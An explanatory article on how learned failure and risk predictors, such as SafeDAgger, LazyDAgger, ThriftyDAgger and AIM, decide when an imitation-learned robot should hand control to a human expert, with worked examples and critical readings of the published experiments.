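# Learned failure and risk predictors that decide when a robot requests human control

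## Why would a robot need a learned model to decide when to ask for help?

Learned failure and risk predictors are models that run alongside a robot's control software and decide when the robot should request human control. They come from imitation learning, a branch of robotics in which engineers train a behaviour from recordings instead of programming it. A person steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings at each moment, along with the person's command. A neural network then learns to predict the command from the readings. The learned function is called the policy, and the person whose behaviour it copies is called the expert, though in some experiments the expert is a computer program.

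Behavioural cloning, the simplest version of the method, adjusts the policy until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible. A neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a vehicle this way in the late 1980s. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, still describe it as a standard approach. It now underlies vision-language-action models, large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output actions.

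### How small errors grow

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model's outputs don't affect its later inputs, as when a spam filter classifies one message without changing the next. This assumption fails for a robot because each action helps determine what its camera shows next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how these errors accumulate. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the policy would make Tε errors on average. But the first error can carry the robot into a state that the recordings do not cover, and in the worst case every action after that is wrong. The first error can happen at any of the T steps and lead to up to T wrong actions,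 so the expected number of additional errors can reach T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error probability of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't affect later steps.

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) describe this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, where they trained a small drone to fly between trees. Their human pilot turned away from trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The trained policy was slightly worse than the pilot and brought the drone head-on towards trunks, closer than the pilot had ever come. The recordings contained no examples of the hard turn it then needed. Adding more recordings of the same kind does not necessarily help. In a kart-racing game, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found that a cloned policy did not improve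 with more expert laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries.

Later theory gives a worse result for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as velocities. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when the expert and policy are both smooth and deterministic, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. Ways to avoid this include sufficiently varied recordings and policies that output a short sequence of actions at a time. Nearly all large robot policies now output such sequences, and Lazzati and colleagues confirm that this reduces compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how many actions a robot executes per prediction and found that compounding error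 strongly affected the results only with the smallest training set, 100 demonstrations.

So compounding error probably explains a smaller share of failures today than it did in 2010, but the policies still fail often. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) tested a large pretrained policy on a real arm in four household-style tasks. Before any correction, it succeeded in 20 to 75 percent of attempts, depending on the task.

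### Asking the expert about everything

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), and most later methods build on it. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy is trained on the recordings. The robot then runs that policy, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the correct action. These labelled states are added to the old data, a new policy is trained on all the data, and the cycle repeats. In the kart game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

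The guarantee also improves. If ε is now the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert acts from then on. u is a small constant when an expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when one mistake ruins the attempt, and then the advantage over cloning disappears.

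All this requires an expert who can label every state. A program can do this easily, but a person soon tires, as Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The person's labels also get worse because the robot does not carry out their commands. The drone pilot, who could not feel the effect of the joystick, tended to turn too hard and reacted late to the drone's movements. The team eventually replayed the video at a third of its speed so that the pilot could label it afterwards.

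In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Policies trained on 60 ordinary demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time. When after-the-fact labels replaced 40 of the 60, success fell to about 40 percent. Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own steering commands in the labelling interface. Their labels correlated with the original commands at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. This was a pilot study of a single task. The states the robot reached through its mistakes were also harder to learn from, so bad labels may not account for the whole gap.

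*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the expert decide instead. The expert watches the robot, takes over when it gets into trouble, and has full control until handing back, which produces natural commands and better labels. But the expert must watch the robot all the time and so cannot do other work, and watching several robots at once is even harder.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a robot's own requests for help from expert labelling and human takeover. The robot must decide whether to ask before it has the facts that would justify asking. It can learn what the expert would do only by consulting the expert, and the method is supposed to avoid doing that at every step. A failure becomes apparent at the end of an attempt, and a collision on impact. The robot therefore needs a predictor to estimate these facts in advance from earlier experience.

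### The request loop

At each step, the robot takes in an observation and the policy proposes an action. The predictor gives the situation a single numerical score. If the score stays below a threshold, the robot carries out the action and the loop starts again. If the score crosses the threshold, the predictor raises an alarm, the robot requests human control, and the expert takes over. Later, the expert or a second rule hands control back to the robot.

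Handing back sounds like a detail, but it settles much of the cost. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, write the burden on the expert as

B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of switches between robot and human control, L the time lost at each switch, and D the number of actions the expert performs. An expert who takes over ten times for two actions each pays 20L + 20 time units. Taking over twice for ten actions each costs 4L + 20. If walking to the robot takes 30 units, that is 620 against 140 for the same amount of steering. LazyDAgger therefore hands back only when the robot's proposed action comes closer to the expert's than the request threshold demands, and it can compare the two directly, since the expert is steering at that moment. Li and colleagues avoid the question by leaving the expert in charge until the attempt ends.

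During training, a request for help lets the expert save the current attempt and provide corrections for the next round of learning. The policy changes with each round, so a predictor tied to one version of it then needs retraining or a new threshold. After deployment, the policy usually stays fixed, and requests are useful only for preventing failures.

A predictor can be good for training a policy but mediocre for deciding when the robot should request help, or the reverse. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compared several methods on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The policy trained with SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's method for predicting disagreement with the expert, succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts alone, no better than behavioural cloning, but in 17 of 20 when it could request help. LazyDAgger succeeded in 48 of 100 alone but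 only 11 of 20 with help available. ThriftyDAgger, which adds an estimate of the chance of failure, succeeded in 73 of 100 alone and all 20 with help. SafeDAgger therefore did worse than LazyDAgger alone but better with help, although 20 attempts is a small sample.

### Three things to predict

A predictor might estimate action deviation, the distance between the robot's action and the expert's in the same state. Suppose the gripper is carrying the ring through open air and the policy swings three centimetres wide of the expert's path. The deviation is large but hardly matters, because the next few movements can correct it. At the peg, where the ring has perhaps two millimetres of play, a deviation of three millimetres sets the rim on the edge and the ring jams. A predictor of action deviation with one fixed threshold will tend to trigger a request for help in the first case but not in the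 second. Hoque and colleagues make this objection in the ThriftyDAgger paper, and it is hard to answer if the score measures only distance.

They instead propose task-failure risk, which is one minus the estimated probability that the robot reaches its goal if left alone. This risk is low while the ring is in open air and high once the ring has wedged, regardless of what the expert would have done. The usual estimator is a Q-function, a learned prediction of how the task will turn out after a given action.

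The jammed ring has broken nothing, however. The arm can push against the peg until time runs out, and an operator who arrives a minute late finds the same jam. If the gripper instead catches the stand that holds the peg and knocks it over, that is a constraint violation, which means the robot has entered a state that the designers have declared unacceptable and from which it cannot continue alone. A robot can also violate a constraint after reaching its goal, for example by placing the ring correctly and then tipping the stand over while withdrawing its arm.

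Many systems compute their score from indirect signals, such as how unfamiliar the camera image is or how much several copies of the policy disagree. Li and colleagues use a general-purpose model to estimate task progress, and raise an alarm when progress drops or stalls. Such scores are useful to the extent that they rise and fall with deviation, failure or violation.

### False alarms and missed failures

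A predictor can raise a false alarm, which interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded without help, or miss a failure, which means the attempt fails with no alarm. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The counts below are invented and describe 100 attempts at the ring task, of which 20 would fail without help and 80 would succeed.

| Threshold (invented) | Failures with an alarm | Missed failures | False alarms | Successes left alone |
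|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 24 | 56 |
| Middle | 15 | 5 | 8 | 72 |
| High | 8 | 12 | 2 | 78 |

At the low threshold, the robot makes 42 requests, more than half of them unnecessary. At the high threshold, almost every request is justified, but 12 of the 20 failures happen without a request for help. The predictor can't determine which threshold is best, because that depends on how bad a failure is compared with an interruption.

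AUROC summarises a predictor's performance across all possible thresholds in one number. To calculate it, we give each attempt a single score, such as the highest it reached, and compare every failed attempt with every successful one. With 20 failures and 80 successes, that makes 1,600 pairs. If the failed attempt has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

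The AUROC doesn't account for how rare failures are or how early the alarm comes, and both matter in use. Suppose the policy improves until only 20 attempts in 1,000 fail, while the predictor keeps the rates in the middle row. It then catches 15 of those failures and raises 98 false alarms, so about 87 percent of its requests are needless, even though the AUROC is unchanged. The AUROC also gives an alarm raised after the ring has jammed beyond rescue, past what later sections call the recoverability horizon, as much credit as an early one. Li and colleagues therefore report the average time of the alarm alongside their accuracy figures.

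Someone still has to choose the threshold. In ThriftyDAgger, the user sets the acceptable share of steps at which the robot requests help (1 percent in the ring experiment), and the software sets its thresholds from the scores of earlier states. This controls the expert's workload but doesn't guarantee a limit on missed failures. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set a target share of failures to catch, or of successes to leave uninterrupted.

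Such a target is hard to hold during live operation, because once the expert takes over, nobody learns whether the robot would have succeeded. Li and colleagues measured their predictor on recorded rollouts in which the policy ran to the end without help. In ASkDAgger, the robot shows its planned action when it makes a request, and the expert approves or rejects it, which exposes false alarms. The robot also makes some requests at random, so the expert reviews a sample of its confident decisions too. This approach suits occasional choices, such as where to grasp an object, better than steering commands issued many times a second.

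## How does SafeDAgger predict disagreement with the expert?

SafeDAgger keeps DAgger's cycle of driving, labelling and retraining, and adds a classifier that estimates whether the policy's next action is close to what the expert would do. The robot requests human control when the classifier predicts disagreement. Because the expert can't be consulted at every step, the classifier has to learn from states where the expert's action has already been recorded.

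### From a steering difference to a label

SafeDAgger measures action deviation as a squared distance:

d(s) = ‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²,

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and π*(s) is the expert's. Zhang and Cho, in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, the 2017 conference version of their preprint, apply this to a simulated car and count only the steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1. A state gets the label 1 ("safe") if d(s) is at most a threshold τ, and 0 ("unsafe") if it is larger.

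SafeDAgger uses a threshold of τ = 0.0025. Since d(s) is the squared deviation, this corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05, or 2.5 percent of the full range. If the expert steers at 0.10, a policy that steers at 0.07 is off by 0.03, so d(s) is 0.0009 and the state is labeled safe. A policy that steers at 0.04 is off by 0.06, so d(s) is 0.0036 and the state is labeled unsafe.

"Safe" here means only that the two steering angles agree, because the formula does not include braking. If the expert brakes behind a slow car and the policy steers at the same angle without braking, the deviation is zero and the state counts as safe.

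The classifier outputs p, its estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts it to minimise the cross-entropy loss over N labelled states,

loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

where y is the true label. For an unsafe state (y = 0), only the last term counts. A classifier that gives such a state a 90 percent chance of being safe incurs a loss of −log 0.1, about 2.3. One that gives it a 20 percent chance incurs only 0.22. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

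While the car is driving, the expert takes over whenever the classifier finds "unsafe" more likely than "safe". The threshold τ only determines the training labels, so changing it requires relabeling the data and retraining the classifier.

Zhang and Cho chose τ so that roughly 20 percent of the initial training frames would count as unsafe, which left 77.70 percent as safe. This rule ties τ to the size of the policy's errors, regardless of how dangerous they are. A policy twice as accurate would get a smaller τ, and the worst fifth of its frames would still count as unsafe. A classifier that always predicted "safe" would be right on 78 percent of the initial training frames, and Zhang and Cho do not report how often theirs was right.

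In an appendix to the ThriftyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues attribute a threshold τ of 0.008 to SafeDAgger and use it in their comparison on the ring task, but the preprint and conference version of the SafeDAgger paper both give 0.0025. The mistake probably matters little, because a threshold suited to a steering angle has no particular meaning for a robot arm's commands. The rule of marking about 20 percent of states as unsafe does carry over from one robot to another, and Hoque and colleagues note that 0.008 marks about that share.

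### The algorithm line by line

SafeDAgger's pseudocode has twelve lines. In words, they are:

1. Record the expert driving, and call the recordings D.
2. Record the expert driving again, and keep these recordings apart as a second set, S.
3. Train a first policy on D by behavioural cloning.
4. Compare this policy's actions with the expert's on every frame of D and S, label the frames using τ, and train a first classifier on the labels.
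5. Repeat lines 6 to 10 for a chosen number of rounds.
6. Let the car drive with the current policy and classifier. At every frame, the expert has control if the classifier outputs "unsafe", and the policy has control otherwise.
7. Discard all the new frames except those that the classifier marked as unsafe.
8. Add the remaining frames, with the expert's actions, to D.
9. Train a new policy on the enlarged D.
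10. Label D and S afresh with the new policy's deviations, and train a new classifier.
11. End the loop.
12. Return the last policy and the last classifier.

The separate set S matters because the policy has already been trained to match the expert's actions on D, so it deviates less there than on new frames. A classifier trained on D alone would have too few examples of disagreement. Zhang and Cho also expect S to make the classifier more robust to unseen states than the policy is, but that claim needs separate examination.

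Line 7 saves expert time because the expert labels only the frames in which they are already driving. It also means that a frame the classifier wrongly judges safe never gets a label. Line 10 is necessary because disagreement with the expert depends on the policy. Once the policy has learned to take a bend correctly, the old "unsafe" label for that bend is out of date.

Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually. Once τ exceeds the largest deviation, every state counts as safe and the policy drives all the time, as it does in DAgger. But the algorithm as written does not become DAgger in this limit, because line 7 discards every frame, so the expert labels nothing and the policy stops learning. Zhang and Cho kept τ fixed in their experiments.

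The opposite danger is that the classifier hands over too often. Zhang (2019), in *End-to-end Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a dissertation that retells the SafeDAgger work, concedes that the expert might end up driving most of the time, which would defeat the purpose. Zhang proposes lowering τ to prevent this. By the definition above, that would make the problem worse, because a lower τ labels more states unsafe and leads to more requests. Raising τ reduces requests but lets larger errors through.

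### The driving test

Zhang and Cho tested the method in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, after repainting its roads with up to three lanes. They used seven tracks for training and three others for testing, and put 40 other cars on each training track. The expert was a program with access to the exact positions, headings and speeds of the cars. It stayed in its lane unless a slower car blocked the way, in which case it changed lanes if a neighbouring lane was free and braked if not. The policy received only a small image from a front-facing camera, 30 times a second.

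The policy is a neural network whose first five layers are convolutional. They scan the image for local patterns and turn it into a set of features, from which further layers compute the steering angle and the braking decision. The classifier reuses the output of the fifth convolutional layer, passes it through two more layers, and outputs one probability for "safe" and one for "unsafe". It therefore needs little computation, but it cannot use any detail of the scene that the policy's features leave out.

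In the preprint, Zhang and Cho show twenty frames sorted by the classifier's output and infer that it responds to other cars and the start of sharp curves. This fits their argument that the approach can work because the classifier only has to separate easy scenes from difficult ones, which is simpler than computing the right steering angle for each scene.

Each test run lasted up to three laps and ended early if the car left the road. The cloned policy did not drive well alone, but it drove perfectly, as measured by completed laps and collision damage, when the classifier could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11 percent of the time on empty roads and 10.81 percent of the time in traffic.

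After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly without help. The expert's share of the driving fell over the rounds, but Zhang and Cho show this only in a chart, with an axis marked from 2 to 10 percent, and don't give figures for each round. The share fell much more slowly for policies trained with ordinary DAgger. Zhang and Cho suspect that the classifier creates a kind of curriculum, because it keeps selecting situations that are difficult for the current policy.

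The SafeDAgger paper also reports that DAgger needed up to 39 times as many expert labels as SafeDAgger. In the last round, DAgger collected up to 390,000 labelled frames and kept a random 10,000 for training, while SafeDAgger collected 10,000 selected frames. But DAgger's random choice did not depend on the labels, so it could have drawn its 10,000 frames first and asked the expert to label only those. Comparing policies trained on equal amounts of data is more informative, and SafeDAgger still improved faster in that comparison.

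The result is harder to interpret for a human expert, because a person can't take control for a thirtieth of a second and give it back, as a program can, and Zhang and Cho do not report how many separate takeovers made up the 7.11 percent. They also did not test having the expert drive for the same share of the time at random moments, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the classifier's timing.

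An alarm at the moment of deviation would leave a human driver little time to react. Zhang and Cho trained another classifier to predict the deviation one second in advance, which is 30 frames, or about 22 metres at 50 miles per hour. The paper describes this experiment in two sentences, which report "a similar trend" and conclude that the method is realistic enough to deploy. It gives no lap counts, damage or share of expert driving, and Zhang's dissertation adds nothing. The paper also doesn't explain how the labels were made. If the labels came from recordings of the expert, each one describes whether the policy would deviate after a second of the expert's driving, but an early alarm needs to predict whether the policy will deviate after a second of its own driving.

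### Why deviation is not risk

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the reward that a policy will collect from a given state onwards. Zhang and Cho argue that their classifier returns this value if the reward is 1 when the policy acts exactly like the expert and 0 otherwise. Earlier in the paper, they define the reward for driving as 1 for a run without a crash. These two rewards can differ, because a car can steer differently from the expert without crashing, or stay within 0.04 of the expert's steering and still scrape another car. The classifier also predicts disagreement for only one frame at a time, whereas a value function covers all the reward that follows.

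Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that any single τ is too strict when the robot is far from danger or too lax when it is close, as the ring and the peg illustrated. Even a perfect classifier would not solve this, because their argument is against a version of SafeDAgger that compares the policy's action with the expert's actual action instead of predicting whether they disagree.

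They add that the policy and the expert can agree by chance. Such a match is no evidence that the policy will also match the expert in the next state. They compared two rules on a pendulum that a motor must hold upright, a system simple enough to map every combination of angle and speed. Each rule let the policy act in the same fixed share of these states. The deviation rule let it act in scattered regions where its output happened to match the expert's. The other rule, which measures how much the outputs of ten separately trained networks differ, let it act only near the training data.

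A different problem arises when the expert has several equally good options. Zhang describes a slow car ahead that a human driver might pass on either side. A policy trained to minimise the squared error on recordings of both manoeuvres learns their average and drives straight into the car. Suppose the expert would pass on the left, with an invented steering angle of −0.2.

| Policy's steering angle | Squared deviation | What happens |
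|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | The car passes on the left |
| 0 | 0.04 | The car hits the one in front |
| +0.2 | 0.16 | The car passes on the right |

The safe pass has four times the deviation of the action that causes the crash. With τ = 0.0025, the classifier would learn to flag both, so the driver would have to take over from a car that was overtaking safely. No value of τ can flag the crash without also flagging the safe pass.

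The labels also become inconsistent. If the policy always passes on the left and the human does so half the time, near-identical images are labeled "safe" in half the recordings and "unsafe" in the rest. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest at p = 0.5, the boundary between driving on and requesting help.

None of this could arise in the TORCS test, because the rule-based expert always tried the left lane first. Menda and colleagues explicitly state that their method also assumes an expert with mainly one preferred action.

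### Why use deviation anyway?

Deviation labels are easy to collect, which is a great advantage. Every frame the expert drives provides one, so recording at 30 frames a second gives 1,800 labels a minute, and none of them requires a crash. They also don't require anyone to define success. By contrast, ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, estimates the chance of failure, so it needs a function that recognises when the robot has reached its goal. That function is easy to write for putting a ring on a peg, but much harder for a car that is meant to drive indefinitely or a household task whose result is a matter of judgement.

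Deviation is also a sensible basis for choosing which states the expert should label during training. Behavioural cloning minimises the same squared distance that the classifier is trained to predict, so the policy has the most to learn from frames with a high predicted deviation.

The objections above apply most strongly to treating a single large deviation as a sign of danger. Consistently small deviations are more reliable evidence of safety, because a policy that stays very close to the expert in every state it visits will do roughly what the expert does. DAgger's guarantee depends on this. Large deviations are often harmless, but a predictor that flags them all will still catch many of the harmful ones, which may be why SafeDAgger's requests were useful even on the ring task.

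### Measuring the deviation while the expert drives

SafeDAgger uses the same classifier to decide when the expert takes over and when the expert hands back control. One wrong prediction of agreement can end an intervention after a step or two. The robot then gets into trouble again and requests help again.

Hoque and colleagues' LazyDAgger uses this classifier to decide when to request human control, but returns control to the robot based on the measured deviation between the robot's actions and the expert's. For two of three simulated walking robots, the deviation had to fall to a tenth of the request threshold before the robot regained control, and for the third, to half. During training, LazyDAgger adds random noise to the expert's actions so the recordings cover more states around the point where the robot needed help.

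This reduced switches between robot and expert by 79, 56 and 46 percent on the three walking robots, compared with SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues also tried a version that kept the noise but used the classifier to decide when to hand control back to the robot. That version produced worse policies on two of the robots and a similar one on the third.

A test on a real robot arm isolates the effect of measurement better. The arm had to smooth a crumpled piece of fabric, align it and fold it into a triangle, using a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations. The test involved no further training or added noise, and both thresholds are listed as 0.004. The two methods therefore differed only in whether the robot regained control based on a predicted or a measured deviation.

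| Ten trials each | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 8 |
| Switches between robot and expert | 53 | 21 |
| Actions by the expert | 34 | 43 |
| Failures from running out of actions | 5 | 0 |
| Failures with no request despite a large deviation | 3 | 2 |

The cloned policy without help never succeeded. Ten trials is a small sample, but the gap is wide and the failures fit the explanation. SafeDAgger's interventions ended so early that the robot reached its 15-action limit before finishing. LazyDAgger needed slightly more expert actions but far fewer switches. If a switch takes as long as L actions, the total burden is 53L + 34 for SafeDAgger and 21L + 43 for LazyDAgger, so LazyDAgger's is lower when L is above 0.28. The advantage is less certain where switching is almost instant. On two of the simulated walkers, LazyDAgger's burden was lower only if L was above 4.3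 for one and 7.6 for the other.

The last row of the table is more worrying. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the classifier raised no alarm while the true deviation was high. The robot can't catch this error by measuring the deviation itself, because it has no expert action to compare with its own until it has requested human control.

LazyDAgger also leaves the user with two thresholds to tune. Hoque and colleagues start from the 20 percent rule, raise the request threshold until the switches become tolerable, and then lower the other threshold. Each new setting requires another training run with the expert present. They found that the burden on the expert changed little over most of the range but jumped when the request threshold was very low. When it was too high, the policy could suffer because the robot asked for help too rarely.

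### Predicting deviation before it happens

Zhang and Cho suggested that a future classifier could score a state together with an action and predict safety at the next step, which would make it more like a Q-function. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a similar method, AIM. It trains a Q-function to output −1 for the expert's action in a recorded state, and +1 for the policy's action in the same state if the squared distance between the two actions exceeds a threshold. The robot requests help when its proposed action scores high.

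So far this is SafeDAgger's label attached to an action. What is new is a second loss term, which pulls the score of each step towards a discounted version of the score that follows:

Q(s, a) → γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the possible actions there, and γ is a number slightly below 1. A high score in one state thereby raises the scores of the states that lead to it. If γ were 0.99, a score of 1 would pass back as about 0.74 over thirty steps. The score can therefore start to rise before the policy deviates, which gives AIM a definite mechanism for the early warning that SafeDAgger's one-second experiment left unexplained. Because the formula takes the highest-scoring action in the next state, even if the policy would choose another, it leans towards asking too early.

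As the policy improves, fewer of its actions exceed the threshold, so the scores fall and requests become rarer. Cai and colleagues tested AIM in a driving simulator and in grid-world puzzles. They report a 40 percent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in learning efficiency and in how much the expert had to take over. For training a policy, a predictor built on deviation thus outperformed one that includes an estimate of task failure, but these results do not show which prevents more failures after training.

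AIM's labels also rest on the assumption that an expert would step in whenever the two actions differ by more than the threshold. But a driving instructor who would have overtaken on the left has no reason to grab the wheel when a pupil overtakes on the right with plenty of room.

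## How can a Q-function estimate the chance that the task will fail?

AIM's Q-function carries predicted disagreement back from later states to earlier ones. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, uses the same mechanism to carry back whether the robot reached its goal. The resulting Q-function, called the goal critic, estimates the policy's chance of success without help.

### How goal information spreads backwards

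The goal critic learns from recorded steps. Each step consists of a state s, the action a that the robot or the expert took there, and the next state s′. Training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards a target y:

y = 1 if s is a goal state, and y = γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise,

where π(s′) is the action the policy would choose in the next state and γ is the discount factor, as in AIM. The loss is half the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of rule a backup, because it computes each estimate from the one that follows it. The risk is then

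risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s)).

Suppose the ring task had only four states, and the policy always moved from each to the next. Every estimate in the table starts at 0, and each pass updates all four states using the estimates from the pass before. γ is set to 0.9 to make the discounting visible.

| Pass | Ring on the table | Ring in the gripper | Ring above the peg | Ring on the peg (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
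| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The goal is the only state with a fixed target, and each pass carries its value one state further back.

Suppose that the ring jams in a quarter of attempts when the robot lowers it from above the peg, and that a jammed ring never comes free. The critic's training target is then 0.9 in three quarters of these steps and 0 in the rest. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.675, and the estimates for the two earlier states settle at about 0.61 and 0.55. The critic therefore learns something like a probability of success from a record of successes and failures, and its estimate reflects the risk of a jam while the ring is still on the table.

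The training target uses the policy's own next action, even when the expert made the recorded move. If the expert lifts the ring clear of an obstacle, the critic learns how likely the robot is to finish the task from there on its own. Assuming that the expert would stay in control would make the estimate too optimistic for deciding whether the robot needs help.

### Reading the value as a probability

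Hoque and colleagues set γ to 0.9999 and end every attempt after 175 steps. If the policy were certain to succeed, but only on the last step, the value at the start would be 0.9999^175, or about 0.98. Discounting lowers the estimate by at most two percentage points, so a value of 0.75 means roughly a 75 percent chance of success.

With a smaller γ, the value would depend on both the chance of success and the time it takes. With γ = 0.99, certain success 175 steps away has a value of 0.17. A one-in-four chance of success 35 steps away has nearly the same value, 0.18, though the robot needs help far more in the second case. *Q-OIL* (2026), which studies learning from human interventions, uses such values to measure the time left to the goal.

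But a γ so close to 1 makes failure slow to learn. A jammed ring stays jammed, so the next state is the same as the current one and the target is 0.9999 times the current estimate. Nothing else in the published loss lowers the estimate, because it doesn't set a target of 0 when an attempt runs out of time. If the estimate for the jam started at 0.5 and each update moved it all the way to its target, it would take about 6,900 updates to halve. A neural network changes its estimates for many similar states at once, so the real speed may be quite different. The critic evidently learned something about jams, since the paper's examples of risky states include a ring wedged against the peg.

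The missing zero also means that the critic does not account for the time limit. Its input includes the arm's joint angles and the ring's position and orientation, but not the current time step. A robot that has not yet picked up the ring gets the same risk at step 20 as at step 170, when it has almost no time left. Hoque and colleagues define success as reaching the goal within the limit, but their Q-function has no limit. As defined, it also adds a reward for every step spent in the goal, so a robot that stayed there for three steps would have a value near 3 and a risk near −2. The training target avoids this by stopping at the goal, and a sigmoid function keeps the network's output between 0 and 1.

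ThriftyDAgger uses the scores of earlier states to set its threshold for requesting help, so only the order of the scores matters, and they don't need to be accurate probabilities. A critic whose estimates were half the true risk everywhere would trigger the same requests. Hoque and colleagues therefore require the critic only to separate risky states from others, which is easier than ranking every possible action well enough to train a policy.

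### Training the critic

Goal states are rare in the recordings. The 30 demonstrations of the ring task contain 2,687 steps, or about 90 each, and show the goal only at the end. A batch of 50 random steps would often contain no goal state, so Hoque and colleagues fill 10 percent of every batch with steps that include one.

This may make the critic too optimistic near the goal. Suppose the robot lowers the ring from a given position and succeeds half the time. If the batches contain the successful steps ten times as often as the failed ones, the average target is about 0.91 instead of 0.5. This happens if the rule selects steps that lead into a goal, but not if it selects only steps that start in one, and the paper's wording allows both readings.

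Because the policy keeps changing, the robot makes ten new attempts with the current policy every 2,000 training steps to update the critic. The paper's reported total of 10,000 training steps doesn't include these attempts, since the 4,153 expert actions and 5,847 robot actions already add up to 10,000. Ten attempts can take up to 1,750 steps, so they can nearly double the robot's running time.

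The paper is inconsistent about which data train the critic. In the section on risk, the critic learns from steps collected by the expert, in demonstrations and interventions. In the overview and the pseudocode, it also learns from the robot's own steps, and the ten fresh attempts would serve no purpose without them. The difference matters because the training target depends on the value of the robot's action in the next state. If the critic is trained only on expert steps, its estimate of that value is a guess wherever the robot's action differs from the expert's.

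### The ring experiment

Hoque and colleagues gave every interactive method the same 30 demonstrations and 10,000 further steps, during which a person could take over by keyboard. Behavioural cloning received 45 demonstrations instead. The researchers then tested each finished policy in 100 attempts without help and 20 with help available. One version of ThriftyDAgger had no goal critic and requested help only in unfamiliar states, which it recognised by disagreement among five copies of the policy.

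| Method | Successes alone (of 100) | Successes with help (of 20) | Expert actions in training, beyond the demonstrations | Expert actions per successful attempt with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 1,540 | 19.5 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 996 | 12.6 |
| HG-DAgger (the expert decides) | 57 | 20 | 1,705 | 17.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 936 | 9.8 |
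| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 4,153 | 21.3 |

Adding risk raised the robot's success without human help from 49 to 73 out of 100, a gap too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts. But the policy may have improved because the expert's interventions were longer, rather than because the critic chose better moments to ask for help. The full version received more than four times as many expert actions in training, mainly because it also uses risk to decide when to hand back control. The expert keeps steering until the measured deviation is below its average and the risk is below its median over earlier states. The comparison would have been fairer if both versions had received the same number of expert actions. Each method also had only one training run, so the results don't show how much success varies between runs.

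In a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, the full version succeeded without human help in 52 of 100 attempts, and the version without risk in 31. The expert supplied 4,196 actions to the full version and 841 to the other, so the same doubt applies here.

The results with help available are even less certain. A method that fails 14 percent of the time would complete 20 attempts in a row about once in 20 tries, so a perfect score does not show that the robot always asks when it should. The difference between 20 and 18 successes does not show that risk helped, either. If both versions were equally reliable and there were two failures in 40 attempts, both failures would come from the same version almost half the time. A gap as large as 20 to SafeDAgger's 17 would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time. Only the gap between 20 and LazyDAgger's 11 is clearly more than luck,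 since one that large would occur by chance about 0.1 percent of the time.

Even with more attempts, these scores would not measure the critic's accuracy. A robot that requested help at the first step of every attempt and left the expert to do the whole task would also score 20 out of 20. Counting the expert's actions would reveal this strategy, but not whether any particular request was necessary. Each method also used its own policy in the tests, so one robot may have been in trouble less often than another. ThriftyDAgger requests help for unfamiliarity as well as risk. During training, unfamiliarity triggered requests at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent. When only the critic could trigger requests, the robot succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts with help available.

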